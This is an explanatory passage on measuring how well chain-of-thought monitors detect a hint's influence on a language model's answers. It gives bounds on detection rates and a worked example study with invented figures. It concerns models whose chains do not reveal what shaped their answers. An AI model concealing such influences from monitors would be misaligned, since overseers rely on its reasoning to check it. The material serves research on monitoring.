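*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper on the same idea, explains why the reward can't be enough. A monitor can use a chain of thought only if the chain shares information with the output, but it may still fail to extract that information.

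The choice of measure can even decide whether training appears to have worked. In a hint test, nobody knows which hinted answers would have occurred anyway, so Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, calculate a range. Let m be the share of hinted answers that the monitor links to the hint, and R the smallest share that the hint must have caused. The detection rate for answers the hint really caused then lies between

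$$\max\left(0, \frac{m+R-1}{R}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1, \frac{m}{R}\right)$$

Fu and colleagues trained models in three ways to describe the role of such hints, and the models' scores generally improved. But on one set of logic questions, Qwen3.5-4B's score rose by 12.45 points when based on the upper limit and fell by 6.22 points when based on the lower limit.

A change in how often the hint works can produce this pattern even if disclosure stays the same. If m stays at 60% while R falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the upper limit rises from 67% to 86% and the lower limit falls from 56% to 43%. A study that trains a model on a process measure should therefore report both limits where they apply, and test the model on measures not used in training.

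### One study from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know whether a "plan first, then calculate" template helps a model with word problems like Beth's. The numbers below are invented.

Software generates 400 new problems, so the model can't have memorised them and the team knows every intermediate result. Before the first run, the team writes down its comparisons, its rule for extracting answers, and the smallest gain it would care about (three points). It runs each condition ten times per problem and logs every prompt that reaches the model.

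| Prompt | Text before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | None | 62% |
| Template | None | 64% |
| Template | Dots, as many tokens as the model's own steps | 66% |
| Template | The model's own steps | 80% |

**Paired accuracy.** The template raised accuracy by 18 points, with a 95% interval from 14 to 22. Accuracy rose by at least 50 points on 100 problems and fell by at least 50 points on 16. The team can claim that the template raises accuracy on new problems of this kind by more than the team's minimum, and that it makes a few problems much harder for the model.

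**Controls.** The template without any steps accounts for 2 points of the gain and the dots for another 2, which leaves 14 for the content of the steps. Accuracy is still 77% when the team deletes every mention of the final answer from the chains. Subject to the usual doubt about dots, the team can claim that most of the gain comes from what the steps say and that copying a stated answer explains little of it.

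**Step checks.** Two annotators check 200 chains that end in the right answer, without seeing the answer key. They find a false step in 24 of them, a hidden error rate of 12%. The team can claim that careful readers found no error in the working for most right answers, but not yet that the model used that working.

The team edits 100 chains for problems the model usually gets right without steps and 100 for problems it usually gets wrong. In each chain, the team changes one intermediate number, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue. The final answer follows the changed number in 38 chains from the first group and 72 from the second. Rewording the steps without changing their meaning alters only 3 of the 200 answers.

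These results support the claim that the model often calculates from the numbers in its chain, even on problems it could answer without writing anything. In most of the other 90 chains, the model wrote that the number was wrong and redid the calculation, so the results don't show that it ignored the number in those 90.

**Answer timing.** The team forces an answer before the first step and after every later one. In 63% of chains, the answer before the first step matches the final answer. Another 20% go from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, which accounts for the rise in accuracy from 64% to 80%. The team can claim that the steps improved the outcome in about a fifth of the runs, allowing for random variation between attempts. It can't claim that the steps in the 63% were useless, because the edits showed the model using numbers on problems it could already solve.

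For the hint test, the team adds a line to tell the model that the teacher expects a particular wrong number. The model gives that number on 80 of the 400 problems, compared with 8 when there is no hint, so R is 72/80 = 0.9. The teacher's expectation appears as a reason in 48 of those 80 chains, so m is 0.6. By Fu and colleagues' formula, a reader can learn of the hint's influence from the chain for between 56% and 67% of the answers it caused. The team can claim that these chains often reveal this kind of influence, but a reader who sees no mention of the teacher can't conclude that the hint had no effect.
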